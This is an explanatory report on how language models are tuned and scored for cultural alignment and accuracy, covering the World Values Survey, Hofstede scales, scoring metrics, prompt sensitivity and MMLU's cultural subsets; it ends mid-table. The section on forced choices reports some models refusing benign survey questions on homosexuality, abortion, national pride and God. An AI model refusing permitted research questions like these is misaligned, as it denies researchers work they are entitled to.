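# Accuracy and Cultural Alignment in Language Models: Tuning Methods, Trade-offs and Measurement

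## What accuracy and cultural alignment are, and three ways they can conflict

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and people in many countries now use assistants that run on them. Accuracy and cultural alignment are two of the standards by which developers judge these models. Accuracy is how often a model gets the right answer to questions of knowledge and reasoning. Cultural alignment is how closely the values and judgements in its answers match those of a stated population, such as adults in Indonesia. The polite way to receive a birthday present may differ between Jakarta and Oslo, even though facts such as the boiling point of ethanol do not. Developers who want a model to meet both standards have to find out whether raising one lowers the other.

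### How developers train and test a model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make it better at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then trains it to follow instructions and decline some requests. There is no common standard for post-training, and each company follows its own priorities, as *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* pointed out in 2024.

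Four training methods recur in work on culture. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further on example inputs paired with the outputs the developer wants. Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter takes little computation because it freezes the original parameters and trains only a small set of added ones. The adapter in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) took less than 15 minutes to train on a single graphics processor. Preference tuning trains a model to favour answers that people rate higher, or that a reward model (a second model trained to predict those ratings) scores higher. Continued pretraining trains a model further on next-word prediction, using a large body of new text, such as text from one region.

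Values can enter unintentionally at any of these points. Czolgowski and Iyasele note that people who rate answers bring their own backgrounds, and researchers at Stanford found that post-training had steered many models towards Western tastes. In Stanford HAI's *The Challenge of Aligning AI ChatBots* (2024), Michael Ryan, one of the researchers, describes a Muslim user asking a chatbot to complete a sentence about going out with friends to drink, and the chatbot supplying "whiskey". Ryan adds that the raters often come from Southeast Asia, so a surplus of American raters cannot be the whole explanation for the Western preference.

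Developers measure accuracy with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with answer keys. The score is usually the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. MMLU, which appears in many studies of cultural tuning, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects from biology to law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The score alone does not show which questions the model missed, or whether it missed them because it lacked the relevant knowledge or because the grader could not process the format of its reply.

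### Language, knowledge and values

A model can be fluent in a language and know a lot about the people who speak it, yet give answers that reflect another culture's values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) treats language, factual knowledge about cultures, and values as separate subjects of research. Cultural knowledge includes facts about holidays and table manners, for example, while values are what people appeal to when they justify their actions.

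Sarvam-M, an Indian model of 24 billion parameters, shows how far these can come apart. Its developers trained it on Hindi and nine other Indian languages. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, gave it 46 multiple-choice questions about Indian customs, and it got 79% right. They also gave it questions from international opinion surveys, one of which asks whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Among Indian respondents 30% had answered "very good" and 17% "very bad". The model put 98% of its probability on "very bad", which is also what 63% of Americans had chosen. So it has the language and much of the knowledge, and on this question it lacks the alignment. (Whether anyone should want a model to match public opinion on military rule is a fair question, and a separate one.)

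A model that can identify a local norm may also fail to follow it when giving advice. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models of 8 to 27 billion parameters on 9,261 everyday scenarios written for 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands over a wrapped present, and the local norm is to set it aside and open it later. When the prompt named the country and offered two options, the models picked the local behaviour 76% to 87% of the time. When they gave advice in their own words, only 58% to 75% of the answers fitted the norm. With no country named, the advice fitted English-speaking countries better than the rest by 22 to 26 percentage points. *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar gap in models of the GPT-4 generation, which could tell countries' values apart fairly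 well but did not consistently follow them when giving advice. Multiple-choice tests of cultural knowledge will therefore tend to overstate how well a model's advice fits local norms.

### The World Values Survey and where models sit on its map

Researchers need a record of what a population values before they can call a model aligned with it. Most studies take this record from the World Values Survey (WVS), which has run in waves since 1981 and now covers about 120 countries and territories.

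The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed ten of the survey's questions into two scales, which form the axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) lists the questions by axis. The traditional versus secular-rational axis draws on the importance of God, national pride, respect for authority, the acceptability of abortion, and whether children should learn obedience and faith or independence. The survival versus self-expression axis draws on happiness, trust in other people, willingness to sign a petition, the acceptability of homosexuality, and whether security comes before self-expression. Each country is a dot placed at the average of its respondents' scores. Western Europe and North America lie towards the secular and self-expressive corner, and many South Asian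 and African societies lie towards the opposite corner.

The map is a convenient but not entirely neutral summary. The association behind the World Values Survey calls the general drift towards the map's secular, self-expressive corner an "emancipatory moral progression", which is a view about where countries ought to be heading.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known use of the map on language models. The paper's later version covers five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (2024). The researchers asked each model the ten questions, told it to answer as an average human being, and named no country. All five models' answers placed them near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland, 4.10 from Jordan, and an average of 2.42 from the 107 countries and territories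 on the map. All five leaned towards self-expression by a similar amount, but their positions on the other axis varied. Tao and colleagues could not determine what caused the lean, but suggested the English prompts, the training text and the values of an American development team as possible explanations.

Those models are now several generations old. Newer ones mostly lean the same way, but how far they lean varies. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models, several of them Chinese. Ten answered enough of the questions to get a position, and all ten fell in the self-expression half. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most recent of them, leans much less toward self-expression than GPT-4o, scoring 1.28 on that axis against 3.66.

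A model's country of origin does not predict its values either. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) compared eight models with six countries, using a different questionnaire developed by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Five of the models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were closest to the United States. The DeepSeek models were farther from China than from any of the other five countries. Czolgowski and Iyasele also found that Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, fitted Chinese respondents worse than it fitted Americans or Poles.

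The most capable models with results on the map are OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked each model to estimate what share of a population would choose each possible answer. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the estimates were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the real position of each of 40 countries. (The units differ from those of Tao and colleagues.) An estimate at the exact centre of the map would have been 0.40 away on average, so the default is moderately off-centre. When the prompt named the country, the distance fell to between 0.15 and 0.24. This is impressive, but estimating how Jordanians answer a survey tests cultural knowledge more than alignment. The result shows that these models have much of the information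 they would need for alignment. It does not show whose values they express when a user in Amman asks for advice without mentioning Jordan.

### Three conflicts

People use the single phrase "trade-off between accuracy and cultural alignment" for at least three different problems, which call for different remedies.

Tuning a model towards a culture can damage unrelated skills. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters for ten cultures on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Before tuning, the model scored 45.38 out of 100 on MMLU. The average fell to 42.78 after tuning on WVS answers, and to 19.63, worse than guessing, after tuning on NormAd, a collection of short etiquette scenarios from many countries. The lower scores probably reflect a failure to reply in a usable form more than a loss of knowledge. Adilazuarda and colleagues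 also suspect that the model became worse at following instructions.

Cultural alignment can reduce accuracy even without retraining. Dang and colleagues combined a national profile in the prompt with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs. On a sample of 1,000 general test questions, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 53.0% and Qwen-3-4B's from 73.4% to 70.4%. All of these are small models, and the size of the loss depends on the model.

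This loss is an engineering problem, because holding Jordanian views on child-rearing doesn't make anyone worse at algebra. It is a side effect of changing parameters that serve many purposes at once, and a better method may shrink or remove it. Adilazuarda and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained the same Llama model on the etiquette scenarios and the survey answers together, and its MMLU score rose to 50.43.

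A conflict between local views and the evidence is harder to resolve, because no training method removes it. Most questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map have no correct answer, so a model loses no accuracy by matching Egyptian opinion on national pride. The conflict arises when a local belief, law or official position involves a factual claim. For example, according to *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models rated the same account of depression as more severe, and recommended a therapist more often, when it was written in English than in Chinese. Earlier research had found a similar difference in people, so by one standard the models were culturally aligned. But the symptoms were the same in both languages, so at most one of the two assessments can be right.

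Official lines raise the same difficulty more sharply. Suppose a health ministry denies an outbreak that hospital records plainly show. A model for that country can repeat the ministry's denial or report the records. Somebody has to decide which, and that is a question of principle that a developer cannot resolve through engineering. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* lets local versions change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. The question is a practical one for the company. In February 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* described reported work on a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates that would fit the local dialect, culture and law. Adapting to the dialect would not make the model less accurate, but following the law could if it ever required a false statement.

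Sometimes the test causes the conflict. MMLU includes questions on American history and law, and a model that does worse on them after tuning for Vietnam has lost some knowledge, but little or none of its ability to reason. *Global MMLU*, a multilingual version by Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), therefore labels the questions that depend on a particular culture.

Tests of alignment can be less reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad put the same survey questions to each model in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. The change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units, about the distance Tao and colleagues had found between GPT-4o and the average country. That was the extreme case, and another model hardly moved. Still, for 42% of the pairs of model and question, the noise from rewording and random sampling was larger than the typical difference between models. The choice of questionnaire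 matters too. Tao and colleagues found GPT-4 close to Australia and New Zealand and very far from Jordan and Tunisia. Luther and Brown, using Hofstede's questionnaire, found GPT-4 closest to Iran and close to all six countries they studied except the United States. The two studies also differ in prompts and settings, but a reader who saw only one of them would form a firm and quite possibly wrong idea of GPT-4's values.

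These are measurement errors, and the remedy is a better test. In practice, the three problems are hard to tell apart because they can all produce the same change in score. Suppose a developer tunes a model for Vietnam and its score on a general-knowledge benchmark drops by three points. The tuning may have damaged the model's arithmetic. The model may now repeat a local health belief that the answer key marks as wrong. Or it may have got worse only at questions about the American Civil War. Retraining makes sense for the arithmetic but would waste money on the Civil War questions. For the health belief, the developer first has to decide how the model should handle such beliefs. The developer can only find out which problem caused the drop by looking at the individual questions.

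### The choice as users meet it

Some users already make this kind of trade. Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) surveyed 81 people from more than 22 countries. Most of them (83%) had a first language other than English, and 89.5% of that group, or about 60 people, said they switch out of it when they use AI. They mostly switch to English, and the main reason they gave was to get better and more accurate answers. Of all respondents, 63% said an AI system had violated their cultural norms at least once. One complained of getting no answer when asking in Kajkavian Croatian whether tram eleven was running, while English questions about a Toronto subway line worked with any of the line's nicknames.

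Cohere sells multilingual models and has an interest in the finding. It recruited respondents through social media and research circles, and half of them work in technology, so the percentages are weak evidence about users in general. The switch to English is also mainly evidence about language ability, and only indirectly about values. The survey does show that these respondents give up their own language to get answers they trust more, a loss that benchmark scores don't measure.

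## How a population's values become a target and a score

In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) scored GPT-3.5's fit with Egyptians at 48.6 out of 100 and its fit with Americans at 64.9. No answer key exists for questions such as how much a person ought to trust their neighbours, so the researchers built one from survey records. They had to decide which questions to use, whom the model should imitate, how to read its answers and how much credit to give answers that nearly matched. Other teams make different choices, so alignment scores from two papers are rarely on the same scale.

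### Choosing the questions

Most teams start from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which surveyed about 94,700 people in 64 countries and territories between 2017 and 2022. Its common questionnaire has 290 questions, and teams use very different numbers of them. *WORLDVALUESBENCH* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) used 239 and excluded those that lacked an ordered scale or were specific to a region. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) used 143, AlKhamissi and colleagues used 30, and Tao and colleagues used the ten on which the Inglehart–Welzel map is based.

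Czolgowski and Iyasele used a single question, which asks respondents to rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10. They chose it because Americans average 6.7 and Chinese respondents 2.8, a gap large enough for a model to miss by a wide margin, and because questions on abortion or homosexuality seemed more likely to provoke refusals. Those reasons are sensible, but a model could match a country's answers on religion and still get all its other values wrong.

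A question also may not measure the same thing everywhere. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites Alemán and Woods (2016), who warn that the survey's value scales are not comparable enough for cross-national work outside advanced post-industrial democracies. The paper instead uses the European Social Survey, whose short values questionnaire has proved more comparable across countries. But the round it uses covers only 29 European countries and Israel, so it has no data for a developer tuning a model for Egypt or Vietnam.

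### Hofstede's module

The main alternative is Geert Hofstede's *Values Survey Module*, the source of the questionnaire that Luther and Brown used. It has 24 questions and yields scores on six dimensions:

- power distance (how far people accept unequal power)
- individualism versus collectivism
- masculinity versus femininity (roughly, achievement against care)
- uncertainty avoidance
- long-term versus short-term orientation
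- indulgence versus restraint

In one question, respondents rate how important it is to have a boss they can respect in an ideal job, choosing from five options between "of utmost importance" and "of very little or no importance". Equations in the module's manual then turn a group's average answers into a score for each dimension.

The module is convenient for research on language models because it is short and national scores are available for many countries. However, its official conditions of use restrict it to comparing matched samples of respondents from two or more societies, and rule out using it on individuals or a single group. A language model is not a sample of respondents, so it doesn't meet these conditions. The scoring equations also contain constants, which cancel out when a researcher compares two groups scored in the same way, but not when they compare a model's score with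 a national score from another study. A gap between a model and Japan on power distance is therefore weaker evidence than a gap between two groups of respondents.

Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, used the module on ten models, telling each to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries. The answers clustered near the middle of most dimensions whatever the country. This made the raw difference small for countries that really are near the middle, and India's was the smallest. The researchers therefore divided each country's distance from the world average by the models' distance from that country. A model that always gave the world average would score 1. The United States scored 1.99, India 1.02 and Bangladesh 0.59. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below 1, meaning that the models' answers were further from those countries'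 values than the world average was.

### Whose answers the model should match

The simplest value profile is a country's average answer to each question, or the share of its respondents who chose each option. A more detailed profile divides the country into personas, short descriptions of a type of person. AlKhamissi and colleagues described real respondents to the model by region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status, then compared its answers with theirs. They paired each of 303 Egyptians with an American who had the same traits apart from region. They excluded a question for any pair who had answered it the same way, because it could not show whether the model told the two cultures apart. This exclusion makes their test harder than most and their scores lower.

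Czolgowski and Iyasele crossed country, sex, age group and education to get 72 personas, and dropped nine that had fewer than ten respondents behind them. (Poland was not in the seventh wave, so Slovaks stood in for Poles.)

Personas can show that a model fits a country's graduates but not its pensioners. But they allow only a limited match to individuals' views. Earlier research that Czolgowski and Iyasele cite found that demographic traits explain less than 10% of the variation in people's judgements on most subjective tasks. Two married, middle-class women of 45 in Cairo may disagree about nearly everything, and no model can match both of them from the same description.

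The same survey records can provide both the training target and the score. Zhao and colleagues turned the survey into more than 21 million examples, each pairing a description of a person and a question with that person's answer. They set aside 15% of the participants for testing, so a developer can fine-tune a model on the remaining examples and score it on people who were not in the training data.

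### Reading the model's answer

Researchers get answers out of a model in three ways, and the choice affects the score.

The most common method is to let the model write its answer. Czolgowski and Iyasele put their question to each model 100 times per persona and counted the replies, which gives a distribution to compare with the human one. This works only if the researcher uses sampling, in which the software picks each word at random in proportion to its probability. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most likely word, so the model gives the same reply every time and appears to have no variation.

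A quicker method is to read the probability that the model assigns to each option before it writes anything. The 98% probability that Sarvam-M assigned to "very bad" comes from this method. It needs only one query, but the most likely first word does not always match the answer the model then writes.

The researcher can also ask the model to state the distribution directly, by estimating what share of Jordanians would choose each option. Daryani and colleagues did this with the newest models on the map. In earlier experiments that Czolgowski and Iyasele review, stated distributions matched the human data more closely than the results of either of the other methods. But models that could describe a group's opinions accurately often failed to reproduce them when answering as individual members of the group, one after another. A stated distribution is therefore likely to give a model its most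 favorable score.

### Three scores and what each rewards

**Soft accuracy** compares the model with one respondent at a time. On a question with n ordered options, if the respondent chose option a and the model chose option b, the model earns

soft accuracy = 1 − |a − b| / (n − 1)

On a question with four ordered options, a model's answer scores 0.67 if it is one step from the respondent's and 0 if it is at the opposite end of the scale. If the options have no order, only an exact match counts. The final score is the average over all respondents and questions. Partial credit raises the score considerably. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 matched Egyptian respondents' answers exactly only 26.0% of the time and Americans' 39.3%, but its soft scores, which include partial credit, were 48.6 and 64.9.

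The measure is still in use. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, applied it to respondents from 14 countries. Pairs of people from different countries differed by 37.9 points on average, which gives a score of about 62. A version of Mistral-7B that the researchers had tuned on the survey scored 69.9 against the people it was meant to imitate, about eight points above that cross-country average.

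**Normalised Wasserstein distance** compares whole distributions. If each distribution is a row of piles of earth, one pile per option, the distance is the least work needed to turn one row into the other, where work is the amount moved times the number of steps. For ordered options it can be computed from cumulative shares. If F(k) is the share of people who chose option k or lower, and G(k) is the same share for the model, then

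W = |F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + … + |F(n − 1) − G(n − 1)|

Dividing by n − 1, the largest possible distance, puts W between 0 and 1. Many researchers subtract the result from 1, so that a higher score means a better fit.

Suppose that on a four-option question 10% of people choose option 1, 20% option 2, 40% option 3 and 30% option 4. Their cumulative shares over the first three options are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. A model that answers (0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6) has cumulative shares of 0, 0.1 and 0.4. The gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.6. Dividing by 3 gives 0.2, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.80.

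A model that always picks option 3 has cumulative shares of 0, 0 and 1. The gaps add up to 0.7, so it scores about 0.77. It loses only three points even though its answers never vary. The table adds a model that reproduces the human shares exactly and one that answers at random. It also gives the average soft accuracy each model would get without any information about the individual respondent.

| Model's answers | Wasserstein score | Soft accuracy |
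|---|---|---|
| Same shares as the people | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| (0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Always option 3 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Each option a quarter of the time | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Soft accuracy ranks the model that never varies its answer highest, above one that perfectly reproduces the population's distribution of answers, because the median answer is the safest guess about an unknown person. A developer who tunes for soft accuracy therefore rewards uniformity, so the loss of variation that often follows is unsurprising.

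The Wasserstein score ranks the perfect model first, but here it ranks random answering second. Real models can also score below random answering. Zhao and colleagues found that Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models with 7 billion parameters, did worse than a baseline that spread its answers evenly. A score of 0.80 therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for guessing.

The Wasserstein distance has a clear advantage over measures that ignore the order of the options, such as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a question that everybody answers with 1. A model that always answers 2 and a model that always answers 10 have the same KL divergence from the people's answers, although the first is nearly right. The Wasserstein distance also detects failures that an average would hide. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education,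 37% rated the importance of God at 10. The Polish model Bielik-11B, answering as such men, gave a rating of 5 in 90% of its replies. Czolgowski and Iyasele calculated a distance of 0.365 between the two sets of answers.

**Distance on the Inglehart–Welzel map** reduces a model to a single point. The researcher standardises the ten answers and uses principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sums along which the data vary most, to get two numbers. Nguyen and Ahmad rescale these to the map's units with x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01, where PC1 and PC2 are the two components. The score is then the straight-line distance between two points:

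d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

They place GPT-4o at (3.66, 0.18) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at (1.28, 0.39), so the two models are about 2.4 units apart (√(2.38² + 0.21²)).

This score rewards a model for matching a country's average but doesn't account for the spread of opinion within the country. Errors can also cancel out, so a model that is too devout and too tolerant of abortion may still match the country's position on the map. The map also depends on how its axes are fitted. Nguyen and Ahmad fitted them to the averages of 88 countries, whereas *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version fitted to individual respondents, with survey weights and an extra rotation of the axes.

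Some studies report a correlation instead. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) correlates the share of a population in favour of each topic with the share of a model's replies in favour. Most pairs of countries correlate with each other at 0.7 to 0.95, so a model could reach 0.8 with Egypt just by matching views that people share nearly everywhere. None of these scores measures whether the model can still do arithmetic, so a developer needs a joint measure of accuracy and alignment.

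### How stable the scores are

A score should not change much when the researcher changes something unrelated to values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this on five leading models of the time: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They took 180 opinion questions with answers from 15 countries, reversed the order of the options, and asked the models to answer with either a number or the text of the option. These format changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

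An indirect test gave similar results. The models judged pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone, such as an individualist letter and a collectivist one. Their preferences on several dimensions shifted when they had to write an explanation before giving a rating.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether a fit on a few dimensions predicts a fit on the rest. They had models answer Hofstede's questions on behalf of 65 countries and grouped the countries by similarity, first using all six dimensions and then every smaller set. Groupings based on only one or two dimensions agreed with the six-dimension grouping hardly better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so the result points to a limitation of short questionnaires more than of the models.

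They found that when the models answered for a named country, the average distance between model and human answers was 6.14 times the average distance between the human answers of two countries. The ratio was 1.94 with a prompt that software had optimised on half of the questions. By this measure, Nigerians' answers would match Japanese people's answers better than those of a model told to answer as a Japanese person. Part of the gap probably comes from the design, which compared single answers from each model with national averages, and averages lie closer together than single answers do. The drop from 6.14 to 1.94 shows that the gap also depends heavily on the prompt.

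Libovický examined settings that papers tend to mention in passing, comparing four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with respondents in six countries. The questions were in English, German and Czech, and the models answered either directly or after writing out their reasoning, with either greedy decoding or sampling. One measure was the average squared gap between the model's answers and the population's mean answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. By that measure, the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran 0.069. With reasoning and sampling, Mistral-7B's gap from the United States was 0.022, which is within the range for Western countries. When the same model answered the same questions with reasoning and greedy decoding, the gap was 0.188, more than twice the gap between Germany and Iran.

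Most scores also treat each question separately, although people's opinions are correlated. Someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society, for example, is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between each pair of answers, first across respondents and then across a model's repeated runs, and measured how far the two patterns differed. Human populations differed from one another by 0.64 to 0.95, while Mistral differed from Americans by 1.62 even in the set-up that gave it the best average fit, with its answers more strongly correlated than theirs.

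Libovický recommends letting the model reason first and drawing at least 100 samples. Most of the earlier studies the paper lists used between one and ten.

### Refusals and forced choices

Researchers who use forced choices defend them against such criticism on practical grounds. A model that must return a single number has little room to evade the question, and every answer can be compared directly with those of human respondents. Czolgowski and Iyasele sent 31,500 queries and received no refusals.

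They had chosen a question that was unlikely to cause refusals. Nguyen and Ahmad also asked for only the answer, but Llama-3.1-8B still declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 versions of the instructions. AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic, declined the question on national pride. The map needs all ten answers, so neither model has a position on it. Cultures also differ most on these questions, so the missing answers are the ones that matter most.

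Rewording a question can avoid a refusal but make the answers less reliable. AceGPT had refused to answer the survey's question about the importance of God, so Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God". That became the least reliable of the ten questions. When they restored the original wording, the question's noise fell by about a third, and the abortion question became the least reliable.

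A forced choice can create the preference it is supposed to measure. An earlier study had concluded that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues had the model compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and they too found a ranking. When they added a fifth option, "no preference", GPT-4o chose it every time. They don't conclude that survey methods are fundamentally invalid, but they recommend that researchers register their design in advance and try to overturn their own results.

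### Scenarios and stories

Scenarios are the other part of the defenders' case. A question about what a host should do with a present gives a model less reason to refuse than one about abortion, and people can check the material. (Dang and colleagues use scenarios too, in combination with steering.)

CultureLens, the benchmark that Arif and colleagues published in October 2026, is the largest recent example. They used a language model to extract norms from the Cultural Atlas, an online collection of country profiles, and to write a situation and two possible responses for each norm. Human annotators gave the situations 4.79 out of 5 for how well they reflected the norms. Two other language models judged the open answers and agreed with human annotators about 86% of the time. The annotators also accepted 96% of the answers that a judge accepted, so the judges were somewhat strict. These checks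 show that the test is faithful to the Cultural Atlas, but only data from Indonesian respondents could show whether Indonesians behave as their profile describes.

On this benchmark, all three models chose the right response far more often than they gave it in open answers, which is the gap described earlier. Guessing may account for much of the gap, because random guesses would get half of the two-option questions right. With the country named, Qwen-3.5-27B chose correctly 87.3% of the time. If it guessed whenever it did not know the norm, it knew about 75% of the norms, close to the 74.5% of its open answers that were fitting. But guessing explains little of the gap for Gemma-3-12B when the prompt gave no country and only a relevant value, such as the importance of not offending others. It picked the right response 94.1% of the time and produced it 60.8% of the time, and correcting for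 guesses removes about six of those 33 points. The two options evidently also help by showing the model the possible behaviours, which a real user's question doesn't do.

Arif and colleagues also put false norms in the prompt, for example that Indonesians open presents at once. Accuracy on the two-option questions fell to between 29% and 44%, below chance, even though the models often answered correctly when the prompt gave only the country's name. A score from a prompt that supplies cultural information may therefore reflect how readily a model follows the prompt.

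Story-based tests use neither opinion scales nor documented norms. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, asked people and models for the moral of a story. The method relies on readers drawing different lessons from the same plot. The fable of the ant and the grasshopper, for example, can teach that hard work pays off or that those who have plenty should share. The researchers translated plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into 14 languages. Three people wrote a moral for each story in each language, 588 morals in all. The researchers replaced about 12% of the first batch because they appeared to be written by a chatbot.

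They then compared these morals with those of seven models by measuring similarity of meaning, asking people which they preferred, and sorting the morals by the values they expressed. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote morals close in meaning to the human ones, and the human judges preferred them. But the models' morals varied less from language to language and expressed a narrower set of values.

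The human data limit what such a test can show. Morals written by two people who shared a language were on average only 0.011 more similar than morals written by people who did not, against a baseline of 0.42, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. With three readers per story in each language, it is hard to separate the effect of culture from personal taste. A model that gives Koreans and Brazilians much the same moral may be missing a real difference, but these data suggest the difference is small.

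## What accuracy benchmarks measure, and whether abler models fit cultures better

Capability loss is the drop in a model's accuracy on tasks unrelated to culture when a developer tunes it towards a particular culture. To measure it, researchers need a test whose questions are unrelated to culture. MMLU only partly meets this requirement because it includes questions on American history and law.

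### How annotators sorted MMLU's questions

Singh and colleagues had 200 annotators review 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 2,850 in all. At least three people read each question in English and tagged it if answering required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. If at least half of a question's readers applied the same tag, the question counted as culturally sensitive. The other questions counted as culturally agnostic. This gave 792 sensitive questions (28%) and 2,058 agnostic ones. The researchers applied the same labels to the questions' translations in 41 other languages.

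One of the sensitive questions, from professional accounting, asks when a sale under the Uniform Commercial Code, a body of American commercial law, carries an implied warranty that the goods are fit for a particular purpose. The seller has to know the purpose and know that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement. An accountant trained in Amman could reason well and still get the question wrong. One of the agnostic questions describes a factory with a machine that makes ball bearings. Each morning the factory measures the first 30 and stops the machine if their average size is off. The question asks what a Type II error, a failure to detect a real fault, would lead to. The answer is the same in any country, because the machine would go on making bearings of the wrong size.

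The sensitive questions are concentrated on a small part of the world. North America accounted for 64.5% of the region tags and Europe for 20.4%. Western cultures accounted for 86.5% of the culture tags, South Asian cultures for 4% and African cultures for 1.1%. Almost three-quarters of the questions about Western culture required knowledge of the United States.

The label is broad, though. Annotators were told to count miles and gallons as regional knowledge, and the logical fallacies and Hume's account of practical reason as cultural knowledge. They tagged 68% of the humanities questions but only about 3% of those in science and mathematics. Some of the 28% therefore test reasoning phrased in Western terms, and a model that gets worse at those questions may have lost reasoning ability as well as facts about America.

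### Why one MMLU score cannot establish a capability cost

Suppose that tuning a model for Egypt lowers its accuracy by ten points on the culturally sensitive questions in MMLU and has no effect on the culturally agnostic ones. If 28% of the questions are sensitive, the model's overall score falls by 2.8 points. A second tuning method has no effect on the sensitive questions but lowers accuracy by four points on the agnostic ones, so the overall score falls by 2.9 points. The two drops are nearly equal, but only the second method has made the model worse at statistics and medicine.

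Either explanation could account for the 2.6-point fall that Adilazuarda and colleagues measured in Llama after training on survey answers. But the sensitive questions alone can't account for the fall of nearly 26 points after training on etiquette scenarios. If the model originally did equally well on sensitive and other questions, the sensitive ones supplied only about 13 of its 45 points.

A developer learns more from comparing each subset's score before and after tuning than from comparing the two subsets' scores with each other. Singh and colleagues tested 14 models, and the large open ones averaged 66.8% on the sensitive questions and 61.6% on the agnostic ones. This gap isn't evidence of special skill with culture, because the sensitive questions come mainly from the humanities and social sciences, where models tend to do well, while the agnostic ones include the harder science and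 medicine questions. In a smaller version of the test, with 200 questions of each kind per language, models scored lower on the sensitive questions.

Rankings of models also depend on the subset. In an average language, 5.7 ranks changed when the researchers went from the full sample to the sensitive questions, and 3.4 when they went to the agnostic ones. Part of that difference is built in, because the agnostic questions make up 72% of the full sample and a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall one. Most of the moves were also only one or two places. Still, some of them repeated across languages. Qwen2.5-7B dropped three places on the sensitive questions in French, German and Spanish, while the Aya Expanse and Command R models tended to rise. (Both of those families come from Cohere, whose researchers led the study.)

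Translation can also affect scores. Annotators edited 37% of the machine translations they reviewed, and in Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher on the machine-translated questions than on the human-translated ones. A low score in a local language may therefore have little to do with culture or reasoning.

### Language, content and judging in an Urdu test

Translating a test into another language doesn't adapt its content to another culture. Hashmat, Naseem and Raza (2026), in *Pak3H*, did both for three English tests, translating them into Urdu and adapting them to Pakistan. The helpfulness test has 4,445 instructions, the harmlessness test 12,584 pairs of prompts and responses, and the honesty test 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Six Pakistani undergraduates sorted the items, keeping the content of culturally neutral ones and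 rewriting those tied to Western life. For instance, a question about the American Bill of Rights became one about the fundamental rights in Pakistan's constitution.

On the honesty test, GPT-4o-mini scored 88.29% for truthfulness in English and 74.11% in Urdu. The changes in language and content, as well as the judging, could each have contributed to this 14-point drop, and the design only partly separates their effects.

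The helpfulness test is the most informative about language and content, because Hashmat and colleagues report the two kinds of item separately. The score is how often a judge, GPT-4o-mini, chose the model's answer over a reference answer. The table shows how many percentage points lower the score was in Urdu than in English.

| Model | Translated only | Adapted to Pakistan | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
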